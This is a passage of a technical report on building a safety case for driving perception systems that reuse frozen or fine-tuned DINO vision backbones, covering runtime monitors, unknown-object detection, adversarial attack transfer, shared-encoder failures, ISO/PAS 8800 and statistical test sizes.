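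The monitor can run at a lower resolution and frame rate than the task model. A 2,048 × 1,024 image has 8,192 16 × 16-pixel patches, while a 512 × 256 copy has 512, so the monitor would need less than a sixteenth of the computation per frame. Checking only every fifth frame would reduce computation further. These reductions are safest for detecting fog or darkness, which affect the whole image and change slowly. The monitor may miss a small piece of cargo that vanishes at low resolution or appears between two checks.

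The choice of backbone also affects the monitor's speed. On a data-centre graphics card, Keser and colleagues measured about 48 images per second for DINOv2's ViT-L, 56 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 16 for Grounding DINO's Swin-B, which gave the most accurate monitor. Comparing a new feature vector with a fitted density model adds little processing time, but comparing it with every stored training image is slower, and Keser's team considers this impractical in real time.

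A monitor that uses a frozen copy of the original backbone detects images that are unfamiliar to that backbone, but fine-tuning may have distorted the task backbone's features for other images. The monitor would accept these images and the segmentation would fail. The two backbones also share the same pretraining, so some failures may affect both.

Using one frozen backbone for both the task head and the monitor avoids the extra pass and guarantees that both receive the same features. If the frozen features already suit the task, this is a strong practical argument against fine-tuning. None of these studies compares the three arrangements on the same driving task, so a team would have to measure segmentation and detection for each.

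### Unknown objects at the pixel level

A monitor for whole images can flag that something is unusual, but not where it is. A 60 × 40 pixel mattress takes up about 0.1% of a 2,048 × 1,024 frame and may hardly affect the global feature. Pixel-level methods use the backbone's dense features to score how likely each pixel is to belong to an unknown object.

Many of these methods improve detection through outlier training, in which engineers cut objects out of everyday photographs, paste them into street scenes and train the network to treat them as unknown. The table shows results that Shoeb and colleagues collected for methods using DINOv2. Average precision summarises how well a method finds unknown pixels without flagging others. The second figure is the false-alarm rate, the share of other pixels wrongly flagged when the method detects 95% of unknown pixels. The Obstacle Track includes scenes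 at night and in snow, while Lost and Found resembles Cityscapes.

| Method | Outlier training | Obstacle Track | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class score | No | 42.7, 4.3% | 60.2, 12.9% |
| Maximised entropy | Yes | 81.5, 1.0% | 85.4, 1.2% |
| PixOOD | No | 88.9, 0.3% | 85.1, 4.5% |
| Unknown estimation module | Yes, in a separate module | 94.4, 0.1% | 81.0, 1.5% |

Maximised entropy trains the segmentation network to be uncertain about the pasted objects. It greatly improved detection but lowered ordinary segmentation accuracy on Cityscapes from 83 mIoU by about 2 points. In Shoeb's experiments, the drop was 1.6 points for this method and 2.5 for RbA, another method. This is a poor trade if unknown objects are rare, because the network loses accuracy on ordinary frames to improve detection in a few.

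PixOOD shows that outlier training isn't always necessary. It models the DINOv2 patch features of each known class and flags pixels that fit none of them. On Lost and Found, its average precision is about equal to that of maximised entropy, which trains on outliers, but its false-alarm rate is nearly four times as high.

The unknown estimation module, introduced by Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, gets the benefit of outlier training without the loss. The researchers freeze DINOv2 and the finished segmentation head, then train a small module of 788,000 weights beside them. Ordinary segmentation stays exactly the same because none of its weights change. Each pixel's score is

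score = log p_out − log p_in − maxₖ Fₖ

where p_out and p_in are the module's estimates that the pixel is unknown or familiar, and Fₖ is the segmentation head's score for class k.

For example, the module might give both a mattress and an odd shadow a p_out of 0.7 and a p_in of 0.3. If the highest class score is 4 for the mattress and 9 for the shadow, their final scores are −3.2 and −8.2. A threshold of −5 flags only the mattress, because the segmentation head classifies the shadow as road with high confidence.

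Nayal and colleagues also compared frozen backbones in this system. On a version of Lost and Found, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection was 1.6% for DINOv2, 4.1% for CLIP and 18.9% for a Swin transformer trained on labels. DINOv2 also had the best ordinary segmentation, at 82.8 mIoU. In Keser's whole-image tests, by contrast, CLIP did better than DINOv2 on real road objects. DINOv2's strength is in its dense features, which a monitor based on one vector per image hardly uses.

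Most of the improvement came from the outlier training. When the researchers used DINOv2 features but modelled only the known classes, the false-alarm rate was 40.7%. They also applied two older outlier-training methods to DINOv2, and these reduced ordinary accuracy more than they had with the original backbones. This is another sign that careless training easily damages strong features.

Low false-alarm rates for pixels can be misleading. If the road covers a third of a 2,048 × 1,024 frame, a rate of 0.1% still means about 700 wrongly flagged pixels, perhaps enough to look like an obstacle. When Shoeb's team counted whole objects instead of pixels, the unknown estimation module had an average F1 score of 43 out of 100 on the Obstacle Track, although its pixel-level average precision was 94. The benchmark ignores predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels, which excludes some false alarms but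 also some correctly detected debris.

The threshold in these tests is also chosen using labelled unknown objects from the test itself. A manufacturer has few such labels before the car is on the road, and Shoeb and colleagues warn that some methods work only within a narrow range of thresholds. The road team should therefore fix its threshold before testing it on objects and weather not used to choose it.

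## Attack tests and failures shared through a common backbone

Fog, snow and fallen cargo appear by chance, whereas an attacker looks for the input that a system handles worst. A public backbone makes this search easier. Anyone can download DINOv2's weights and work out which small changes to an image most disturb the model's features, without the road team's head, labelled images or a test car. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who has the pretrained backbone and the images to be altered but doesn't know how the company fine-tuned the network.

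### Natural change and deliberate attack

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) distinguish robustness (reliability under ordinary changes such as blur) from security (reliability under attack). They trained heads on a frozen DINOv2 ViT-S using Pascal VOC, a standard dataset of everyday photographs, and measured both.

| Change to the image | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
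|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Brightness doubled | 95.3% | 81.2 |
| Strong blur | 94.5% | 80.3 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 88.5% | 65.7 |
| Attack designed for the task | 0.0% | 11.8 |

The attack typically changed each colour value by about 2.5 levels out of 255, which is hard to see. The other changes are obvious but did far less damage.

A linear model, though simpler than a real network, suggests why random noise is a poor test of security. Suppose the model's score is a sum of the 786,432 colour values in a 512 × 512 image, with weights of equal size but different signs. If each value changes at random by one level up or down, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about 887 times the effect of a single change (the square root of 786,432). An attacker who knows the signs can make every change push the score the same way, so the total is 786,432 times the effect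 of a single change.

Good results in fog or blur are no evidence that a backbone resists attack. Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv3 was the most robust backbone in their comparison on ImageNet-C, but the photographs in that dataset are artificially corrupted to imitate natural changes, not deliberate attacks.

### One attack on several tasks

The main attack in Pulfer's study is designed to move the backbone's features as far as possible from their original values, without using the head. The team compared it with attacks aimed at a particular head, again on the frozen DINOv2 ViT-S.

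| Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Patch features | 0.1% | 11.6 |
| Class token | 7.9% | 19.2 |
| Classification head | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Segmentation head | 40.6% | 9.2 |

The attack on the patch features caused both tasks to fail and was almost as damaging to each as an attack designed for that task. If a car runs several heads on one frozen backbone, a single altered image could therefore disable them all.

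Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, found much the same on street scenes. With a frozen DINOv2 ViT-B and a linear head, an attack on the features, which doesn't use the head, lowered Cityscapes mIoU from 68 to 3, and an attack on the segmentation output lowered it to 0. Knowing the head made more difference in depth estimation, where the typical error rose from 0.46 to 1.29 metres under the feature attack and to 2.74 metres under an attack on the depth output.

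The original DINO did no better, falling from 45 to 6 on Cityscapes under either attack. Since both generations ended close to zero, these tests can't show whether a more general backbone is easier to attack. Image forensics provides some evidence in DINOv2's favour. The 2026 paper *Backbone is All You Need* tested synthetic-image detectors built on several frozen backbones and found that attacks on the DINOv2 detector succeeded at most 62% of the time. That is lower than for the other detectors, but still far too high for a safety-critical system.

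All of these attacks altered digital images. To use one on a car, an attacker would have to interfere with the camera's data or produce a physical pattern that still works from different distances and angles. Pulfer and colleagues note that resizing or flipping the image weakens their attack, but an attacker may be able to get around this. In *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026), a later study by many of the same researchers, flipping the image restored DINOv2's classification accuracy from 0% to 31% under a basic attack, but only to 1% under an attack designed to survive such changes.

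### Self-supervised and supervised backbones

DINO's training did little to protect it against attack, despite early hopes. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (Rando, Naimi and colleagues, 2022) compared DINO with a ViT-B trained on labels. Under the weakest version of a standard attack, DINO had 57% accuracy on ImageNet and the label-trained model had 48%. Under a stronger version, both scored below 1%.

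In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared seven self-supervised methods and one supervised network, mostly using ResNet-50. Attacks reduced ImageNet accuracy by 46% of its original value for MoCoV3, the best self-supervised method, and by 55% for both DINO and the supervised network. DINO lost 42% when it used a ViT-B, but that network is about four times as large. In segmentation, every method lost about three-quarters of its score. A self-supervised backbone that resists attacks somewhat better in classification may therefore offer the road team no advantage.

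### Whether the attack survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the network, so an attack prepared on the public version may stop working. Pulfer's team fine-tuned three backbones on ImageNet and tested them on ten of its classes, using images altered to disrupt the public versions. The table gives accuracy on these images.

| Backbone | Frozen | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
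| Masked autoencoder | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN (another self-supervised method) | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Full fine-tuning blocked most of the attack, while LoRA gave little protection. Features that stay close to those of the original backbone also remain vulnerable to attacks prepared on that backbone, which counts against the usual argument for changing it only slightly.

Zheng's team had reported a much less reassuring result a year earlier. Their attack caused errors on 93% of images after full fine-tuning and 95% after LoRA, averaged over ten datasets and three kinds of pretraining. For DINO alone, the figures were 88% and 94%. All four figures include images the model would have got wrong without the attack.

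Several differences could explain the conflict. Zheng's attack selects the layers whose disturbance is most likely to carry over to the fine-tuned model. It also allows changes of up to 10 brightness levels, while the typical change in Pulfer's tests was about 2.5. Fine-tuning on ImageNet, which has over a million images, may also move the weights further than fine-tuning on the smaller datasets in Zheng's study. The attack on fully fine-tuned DINO was least successful on photographs of house numbers, at 37%, perhaps because reading digits required larger changes to the features. With LoRA, the attack's success rate on the same images was 78%.

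Together, the two studies suggest that full fine-tuning can make an attack harder to transfer but is not a dependable defence. Dense tasks such as segmentation are also vulnerable. When Zheng and colleagues attacked a segmentation system fine-tuned from a masked autoencoder, its score on ADE20k fell from 48.1 to 15.5 mIoU.

The protection also depends on keeping the fine-tuned weights secret. In Çağatan's experiments, the attacker could study the finished network. Attacks tailored to each image reduced accuracy by an average of 60% of its original value with a frozen backbone and 49% after fine-tuning. Universal attacks, which apply one pattern to every image, reduced it by 49% and 43%. The networks most vulnerable to universal attacks before fine-tuning usually remained the most vulnerable afterwards, but for tailored attacks, the vulnerability rankings before and after fine-tuning were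 almost unrelated. Universal attacks are arguably the greater concern for a car, since the attacker doesn't have to calculate a new pattern for every frame.

### What defences cost

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The table includes one such method from Kowalczuk's benchmark and another called Gen-AF, with results cited in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026). It also includes a filter that Belousov's team placed in front of a frozen DINOv2. The attacks differ, so the rows aren't comparable.

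| Defence and test | Ordinary images, before and after | Attacked images, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of DINO, Cityscapes mIoU | 45, then 36 | 6, then 31 |
| Gen-AF, classification accuracy | 82.0%, then 68.7% | 35.6%, then 62.3% |
| Filter before DINOv2, Pascal VOC mIoU | 79.3, then 72.1 | 21.3, then 64.6 |

Hardening DINO lowered its Cityscapes score by nine points and protected it only against the attack on the features. Under an attack on the segmentation output, the hardened backbone scored 3, down from 6 before hardening. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that this kind of training works best when the task's images resemble the training images. They trained on ImageNet, and the only clear gain against task-specific attacks was on STL, which consists of ImageNet photographs.

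The filter reduces each colour to three levels, spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels and then blurs the result. It leaves the backbone unchanged, so it suits systems whose backbone is frozen, but the blurring could also hide a distant pedestrian.

Another defence keeps the backbone frozen and trains only the head on attacked images. When Rando's team tried this with DINO, ordinary accuracy fell by about 4 points, and accuracy under attack averaged 87% on a nine-class task. However, those attacks targeted the original head. When the team aimed new attacks at the latest head throughout training, the defence worked only against very small changes to the images. Under these attacks, the backbone often gave images of different classes features too similar for any head to separate.

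Lei and colleagues claim to avoid the loss in ordinary accuracy by combining two hardened encoders with a third trained only on clean images from the task. In one of their comparisons using DINO, ordinary accuracy on STL was still 2 points below the baseline. The method also must run three encoders on each image.

### Two channels on one encoder

Shared failures can also occur without an attacker. Suppose a system has two safety channels, each of which fails once in 1,000 cases. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million cases. If some failures have a common cause that disables both channels, the chance of a joint failure is

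P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where p is each channel's failure rate and β is the share of its failures that come from the common cause. With p = 0.001, the results are as follows.

| Failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 cases |
| 1% | Once in about 91,000 |
| 10% | Once in about 10,000 |
| 50% | Once in about 2,000 |

If a tenth of failures have a common cause, joint failures are about 100 times as frequent as with independent channels. Making the rest of each channel ten times more reliable, or adding a third channel that the same cause disables, would hardly help, because almost all the joint failures come from the common cause.

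For the road team, the channels could be a pedestrian detector and a runtime monitor that use the same frozen encoder. If the encoder encodes a snow-covered pedestrian as familiar empty road, the detector misses the pedestrian and the monitor raises no alarm. Other failures would affect only one channel, such as those caused by a badly trained detection head or a poorly chosen alarm threshold. So some but not all failures have a common cause, and the table shows how much the proportion matters. The failure rate of one in 1,000 is also optimistic, since the monitors in the driving benchmark missed unfamiliar images far more often than that.

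This arithmetic doesn't apply to attacks, because the attacker chooses when failures occur. Sharing an encoder doesn't always help the attacker, because an attack that simply pushes the features away from their usual values may make them look unfamiliar and set off the monitor. Rando and colleagues found that attacked images were often separable from ordinary ones in DINO's feature space and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. But an attacker who knew about the monitor could try to imitate the features of a familiar image, which might deceive both the detector and the monitor. Pulfer and colleagues describe such targeted attacks but tested only untargeted ones.

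### How far errors coincide

Researchers often measure shared errors with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong, and the expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. A κ of 0 means their failures overlap no more than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. If both systems have the same low failure rate, κ is close to β in the formula above. For the channels with a tenth of their failures in common, κ is 0.10.

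Networks that share no weights can have a much higher κ than that. The highest value in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans by measuring error consistency* (2020) was 0.79, between DenseNet-121 and another convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Two safety channels with that κ, each failing once in 1,000 cases, would fail together about once in 1,260 cases, so the second channel would add almost no protection. Overlap on difficult test images may not carry over to such rare failures, but a κ this high is a reason not to assume that the channels fail independently.

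A different training method may not reduce the overlap in errors. In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020), supervised and self-supervised models shared errors with each other as much as with models of their own kind. Different training images seem to help more. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports less overlap between two ResNet-50 models trained on different versions of ImageNet than between different convolutional architectures trained on the same version. A second backbone for the monitor may therefore add less protection if its pretraining images resemble those used for the first.

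Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain mathematically why models trained on the same data may not make independent errors. If a rare group makes up a fraction q of cases, the chance that n training examples include none of it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a group that appears once in 10,000 images, this is 37% with 10,000 images and 0.7% with 50,000. Every model trained on images that lack the group may fail on it, and retraining from a new random start adds no information about it. Their analysis covers models trained on one dataset, so applying it to heads that share a pretrained backbone is an inference, though a reasonable one if the backbone discards detail that the heads need.

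Evidence about shared features is less direct. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that pairs with more features in common generally shared more errors, although some pairs with few common features still made similar mistakes.

The closest measurement for models with related weights comes from language models. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on a relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong. The 97% figure doesn't measure how often both models failed, and it may not apply to vision.

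None of these studies measures how often a detector and a monitor on the same DINO encoder fail on the same frame. Pulfer's experiments show that several heads can fail together under attack. Shared errors under ordinary conditions are only inferred from the shared weights, and β is unknown.

The road team could estimate the joint failure rate by running both channels on the same labelled scenes and counting the cases where both fail. If it found no joint failures in 30,000 independent cases, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 10,000. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about 3 million independent cases without a joint failure. Consecutive frames of the same pedestrian would not count as independent.

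## Safety standards and the case for reusing a backbone

Before a manufacturer puts the road team's system in a car, an assessor will want a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks such a case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. "The system detects pedestrians in snow" is a claim, and test results from snowy streets are evidence. The argument must justify applying those results to the streets where the car will drive.

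A downloaded backbone complicates the safety case because the team reusing it didn't choose the pretraining images and can't inspect most of them. The assessor has to decide how far tests of the finished system can make up for that.

### What the road-vehicle standards cover

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions such as a broken chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. If DINOv3's weights load correctly and the network still labels a snow-covered pedestrian as road, nothing has malfunctioned, so ISO 21448 applies. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI.

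ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for every use of AI in vehicles, and asks for a safety argument specific to each project. Acceptance therefore depends on the argument for the particular system, and there is no list of approved backbones. ISO says its specification covers trained models installed in production vehicles, so it applies to a backbone that runs in the car even if another company trained it.

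ISO's August 2024 draft lists transfer learning, the reuse of a trained model for a new task, among its "training safety measures", but as guidance in an annex rather than as a requirement. Including it is reasonable because pretraining often improves robustness and calibration, though a reused backbone can also bring weaknesses. The main text on deriving safety requirements concentrates on supervised learning, where engineers can check each training image against its label. They can't do this for DINO's pretraining images, which have no labels.

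A harder question is whether the data requirements cover pretraining. Hawkins (2025) lists these requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for BSI, the British standards body. Developers have to manage the datasets used to develop the AI system, from collection to maintenance, and analyse them for gaps that could make the system unsafe. If "used to develop" includes pretraining, the road team can't comply, because it doesn't have the more than one billion Instagram images it would need to analyse. If the backbone counts as a supplied component, the duty might cover only the team's own labelled images. The team should settle this with its assessor before it starts testing.

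ISO has also drafted a specification, ISO/PAS 8926, for using existing software in systems that follow ISO 26262. Reused code usually has a defined job that engineers can test, such as decoding a camera file, but nobody has defined which 1,024 numbers a backbone should produce for an image of a pedestrian. The team can only judge those numbers by the predictions a head makes from them, so most tests of the backbone test the backbone and head together.

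Deciding what error rate to aim for is also difficult. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. The paper argues that this assumption doesn't hold for level 3 systems, which drive the car in some conditions but can prompt the driver to take over.

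Suppose the manufacturer accepts one missed pedestrian in a million encounters, and a second sensor misses one in 100 of the pedestrians that the camera misses. The camera can then miss one in 10,000. But the one-in-100 rate has to be measured in scenes where the camera fails. If the second sensor also performs poorly in fog, its average miss rate will be too low an estimate for those scenes, and the camera will need a stricter target.

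### A worked example with reused weights

Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a system that detects British traffic signs. Vehicle engineers first work out how many stop signs the car can safely miss per 1,000 miles, then turn this into requirements for each camera frame. For example, the system must detect stop signs in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres. If this is an average over all signs, a system could meet it while never detecting one sign in 20. The road team should therefore set its requirement per pedestrian as well as per frame or pixel.

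The guide then requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across several levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. These levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 when multiplied by the 43 classes of sign. The dataset has only about 52,000 images. Some combinations can't occur, and the developers merge some rare classes and add synthetic images, but most combinations will still have very few real examples. A broadly pretrained backbone is attractive here because it may handle combinations the team has hardly any images of, although this is difficult to prove.

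The developers start from the weights of a model used in an autonomous truck. Hawkins justifies this on the grounds that the two vehicles encounter similar driving scenes, so reusing the weights should speed up training without compromising the safety requirements. The detailed data checks cover the sign images but not the images originally used to train the truck's model. This is reasonable if the old weights are only a starting point and the finished model has to pass every test, but the model could still inherit a weakness that the tests don't trigger.

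The same justification would be weaker for DINOv3. Truck and car cameras both record roads, but most of DINOv3's pretraining images come from Instagram. The road team would have to show with its own results that features learned from such varied photographs suit its streets.

In Hawkins's example, people who didn't develop the model create the final test set, which includes difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. The selected model keeps the required precision up to 0.5 on an artificial haze scale. The stated aim is for the model to do no worse in fog than a competent human driver. The haze result is evidence that it meets this aim only if engineers can relate the scale to real fog and to how well people see in it.

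### AMLAS, aviation and the EU AI Act

Developers use AMLAS, a method from the University of York, to build a safety argument for a machine-learning component as they develop it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have applied AMLAS and related methods to several driving systems, including SMIRK, which brakes automatically for pedestrians. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes AMLAS as focused on assurance during development. When a component uses a downloaded backbone, much of its development took place before the project began, so the team can document its own fine-tuning fully and still know little about the pretraining.

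Aviation has a similar problem. Machine learning guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, includes "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the training process was sound. A company that freezes a backbone and trains a small head controls very little of that process. EASA later proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply those specifications to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

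As adopted in 2024, the AI Act leaves the detailed duties for cars and aircraft to the laws that already govern them. Where its high-risk rules apply directly, Article 25 requires component suppliers to agree in writing with the system's builder on the information and technical access the builder needs. The article exempts suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A team that downloads a free backbone may therefore have no supplier obliged to provide that information or access.

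An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

### A safety argument for the road team

The road team's overall claim could be that, in a stated set of cities, weather and lighting, the system misses fewer than one in 10,000 pedestrians in the car's path. A miss would mean that the segmentation omits the pedestrian for so many frames that the car brakes too late. The team then has to support four narrower claims.

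**The backbone's data suit the operating conditions.** The best evidence would be a count of pretraining images by country, weather, time of day and camera position, and a check for test scenes among them. If the team can't access the images, it can train a linear probe on the frozen backbone and test it separately in each condition. This shows whether the features work in those conditions, but not in conditions nobody thought to test. Testing on recordings made after the backbone's release reduces the risk that overlap with the pretraining images inflates the results.

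*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) distinguishes upstream assurance, which concerns the model's supplier, from downstream assurance, which concerns the company that puts the model in a vehicle. The paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies to vision backbones. The linear-probe tests are downstream evidence for a claim about upstream pretraining, so they should cover more conditions than the team would need if it knew the pretraining data.

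The team needs to show that adaptation preserved the abilities it relied on. This is easy with a frozen backbone, because a checksum can confirm that the installed weights match the downloaded file. After fine-tuning, the team needs to compare the original and adapted versions of the backbone in conditions absent from the fine-tuning data. In the planner tests by Wang's team, the harm from fine-tuning DINOv3 appeared only in unfamiliar styles. If the team has the pretraining images, it can also check for lost abilities on them or mix some of them into the fine-tuning data. Otherwise it has to choose substitutes, which may not be representative.

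To show that the system's uncertainty is usable, the team should measure calibration for pedestrians in each condition, using temperatures or thresholds it fixed beforehand. It should also check whether the planner slows down early enough when confidence falls. If the backbone's training data are undisclosed, the team doesn't know which conditions are new to the backbone, so it is harder to choose which ones to test. Freezing the weights doesn't ensure good calibration, since the frozen encoders that Lehmann's team tested became badly overconfident under cloud.

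To claim that the monitor catches the remaining failures, the team needs to know how many segmentation failures it catches, how often it raises a false alarm and whether the car can respond in time. Results on unfamiliar images aren't enough, because a familiar-looking image can still cause a miss. The team also has to count the cases in which segmentation and the monitor both fail, particularly if they share a backbone. A second backbone may help, but if neither developer discloses its data, the team can't tell how much the two pretraining sets overlap.

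If the evidence for one of these claims is weak, the team can narrow the overall claim. Hawkins lists a requirement to report any part of the input range where the AI doesn't meet its safety requirements, so that the vehicle's designers can respond. A team without good results for snow could exclude snowy roads from the approved conditions. The car would then have to detect snow reliably, so the case would depend more on the monitor.

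### How many tests a failure rate requires

Suppose each pedestrian encounter is an independent trial and the system fails with probability p. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below a limit, the team needs enough trials that a system exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

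For a limit of one in 10,000, this gives 29,956 trials, or about 30,000, without a failure.

A system can fail this test even if it is five times more reliable than required. With a true failure rate of one in 50,000, it has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials. The team can reduce this risk by planning a longer test that allows a few failures.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 50,000 passes |
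|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 87% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 93% |

The team has to choose one of these plans before testing. If it extends the test each time a failure appears, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

Video makes the dataset look larger than it is, because frames of the same pedestrian aren't independent. If 30,000 pedestrians were each filmed for six seconds at ten frames per second, the dataset would contain 1.8 million frames but at most 30,000 independent trials. The number may be lower still, because pedestrians filmed on the same street in the same hour share the light, the background and the camera.

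The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 1% of the encounters take place in snow, the team has 300 snow trials. If none of them fails, the team can conclude only that the failure rate in snow is below about 1%, which is 100 times the target. To claim a rate below one in 10,000 for snow, the team would need another 30,000 encounters in snow.

Choosing between models on the same test also makes it more likely that one passes by chance. Suppose the team tests 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of exactly one in 10,000. If their results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one completed 30,000 trials without a failure. Versions tested on the same images will have related results, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%. This is one reason to keep a final test set that isn't used to choose the backbone or the learning rate.

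Adding a monitor doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of testing needed. If segmentation misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90% of those misses, the combined miss rate is one in 10,000. Showing the one-in-1,000 rate takes about 3,000 encounters. Showing the combined rate with 95% confidence requires the monitor to catch 29 misses out of 29, and at one miss per 1,000 encounters, collecting those misses would take about 29,000 encounters. The team could provoke misses more easily with artificial fog, but monitors sometimes respond differently to artificial and real fog, as they did in the driving benchmark.

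### What carries over when the backbone changes

Fine-tuning or replacing the backbone creates a system that hasn't passed the 30,000 trials. The ISO standard includes a clause on "re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment", but how much testing the team has to repeat depends on what changed. The table gives a reasonable starting point for deciding this.

| Change | What may carry over | What the team should test again |
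|---|---|---|
| New segmentation head on the same frozen backbone | Results for other heads, and for the monitor on its own | The new head, its calibration, and joint failures with the monitor |
| Fine-tuned backbone, including LoRA | Requirements, test scenes and labels | Every head that uses the changed features, and the monitor if it uses them too |
| DINOv2 replaced by DINOv3 | Requirements, test scenes and labels | Everything above with retrained heads, plus overlap between test scenes and the new pretraining data |
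| Same weights on a different chip | Most results, if the outputs match | Outputs and processing time on the new chip |

Replacing DINOv2 with DINOv3 could produce wrong labels without an obvious error. Both ViT-L versions produce 1,024 numbers per patch, so a linear head trained on one will run on the other. But the numbers have different meanings in the two models, so the labels could be nonsense. The software should check at startup that each head was trained on the backbone it is running on.

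Earlier results can still reduce the work, because

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(new version fails where the old one succeeds)

Suppose the old version has passed its 30,000 trials. The team runs both versions on 30,000 new encounters from the same conditions, and the versions disagree on 300. Only those 300 need labels, because the new version can't fail where the old one succeeds unless their answers differ. If the new version is right every time the old one is, then the rate at which it fails where the old one succeeds is below one in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Adding the old version's own bound of one in 10,000 puts the new version's failure rate below two in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence.

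That is twice the original limit. To stay within one in 10,000, the team could show that each term is below one in 20,000, which takes about 60,000 encounters for each. The method reduces labelling but not driving, and it saves less labelling if the two versions often disagree. It also depends on the old results still applying. If the company adds a city or a new camera, the first term is unknown for those conditions, and comparing the two versions can't measure it.

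A company that downloads a backbone's weights and stores them in its own cars decides when to change them, which is an advantage over using a model that the supplier runs online. Lee and colleagues warn that suppliers can update their language models without notice, so the model in use may no longer be the one the assessor approved. With stored weights, a new release from Meta doesn't invalidate the existing tests. It may make the older backbone less attractive, but the team can wait to switch until it has the evidence for the new one.

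### Evidence from cars in use

ISO/PAS 8800 also has clauses on collecting field data and periodically re-evaluating the safety argument. A fleet can generate encounters far faster than a test programme can. For example, if 1,000 cars each meet 30 pedestrians a day, they record 30,000 encounters daily.

Counting the failures is much harder. If the system misses a pedestrian who steps back onto the pavement, there is no collision and the car may record nothing unusual. A low collision rate therefore doesn't mean the miss rate is low. The company could look for misses by comparing the camera's output with lidar, or by running a larger model on stored video, but it would overlook any pedestrian missed by both the original system and the one used to check it.

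All the experiments on DINO backbones described in earlier sections used recorded images or simulators, so they provide no failure rate for systems deployed in cars, hospitals or factories. Incident reports could eventually fill part of this gap, but only if they include enough technical detail. A report that a car failed to detect a pedestrian doesn't show whether the cause was the backbone, the head, the camera or the planner. To find out, investigators would need the camera frames, the exact versions of the backbone and head, and the monitor's output from just before the failure. They could then compare the original and fine-tuned backbones on the same frames to see whether fine-tuning had contributed to the miss.
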